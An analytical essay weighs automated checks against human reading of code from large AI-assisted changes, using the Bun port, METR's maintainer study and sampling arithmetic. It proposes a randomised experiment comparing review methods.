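The Bun port is the best evidence for relying on automated checks. It added about a million lines in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them all, so requiring a complete reading would have meant abandoning the project. The tests and reviewing agents missed at least 19 regressions, but the new version fixed many more old bugs than that. A study by He and colleagues also supports relying on checks, since it found that reversals stayed level while human review fell. Human review is imperfect too. The maintainers in METR's study often disagreed with their own projects' earlier decisions.

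But people still understood the ported program. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, and he read much of the new code alongside the old. He also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching real differences. The translation kept the original structure so that the team could keep maintaining it. A team running the same workflows on a program nobody understood might have accepted the empty stand-ins or failed to see why a test was wrong.

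Reviewers can read less code by sampling it, but this only works for common faults. If 5% of the 1,448 translated files shared a visible problem, someone who read 60 files at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing it. If the 19 known regressions were in 19 different files, the same sample would have only a 55% chance of containing at least one, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Sampling is therefore better suited to judging the process that produced the code than to finding its last few bugs.

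Developers have the strongest reason to understand their code where automated checks catch the least. METR's study showed that maintainers often reject patches that pass the tests, partly because of code quality. He et al. cite studies in which AI assistance left developers with a weaker understanding of their own code. The effect would appear only later, when a service fails and someone has to work out why, so a study of reversals within a few months would miss it.

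How much of the code reviewers read should depend on what the checks can establish. If a pure function has a proof of equivalence, reviewers can concentrate on the specification and anything the proof leaves out, such as running time. For a port, they can rely mostly on the old program and its tests, and read a sample of the code along with the parts that handle memory or security. They should read a new feature more closely, because its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. Someone should always read changes to the tests and the evaluator in full, since these are usually far shorter than the code they check.

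None of these studies settles the dispute, because none randomly assigned changes to different kinds of review. A company could run such an experiment by giving a randomly chosen half of its low-risk changes a full human reading and the other half only the automated checks, then comparing failures and repair time over the following year. It would also need to ask engineers to modify or repair code from both groups, because a difference in how well they understand the code might not show until then.
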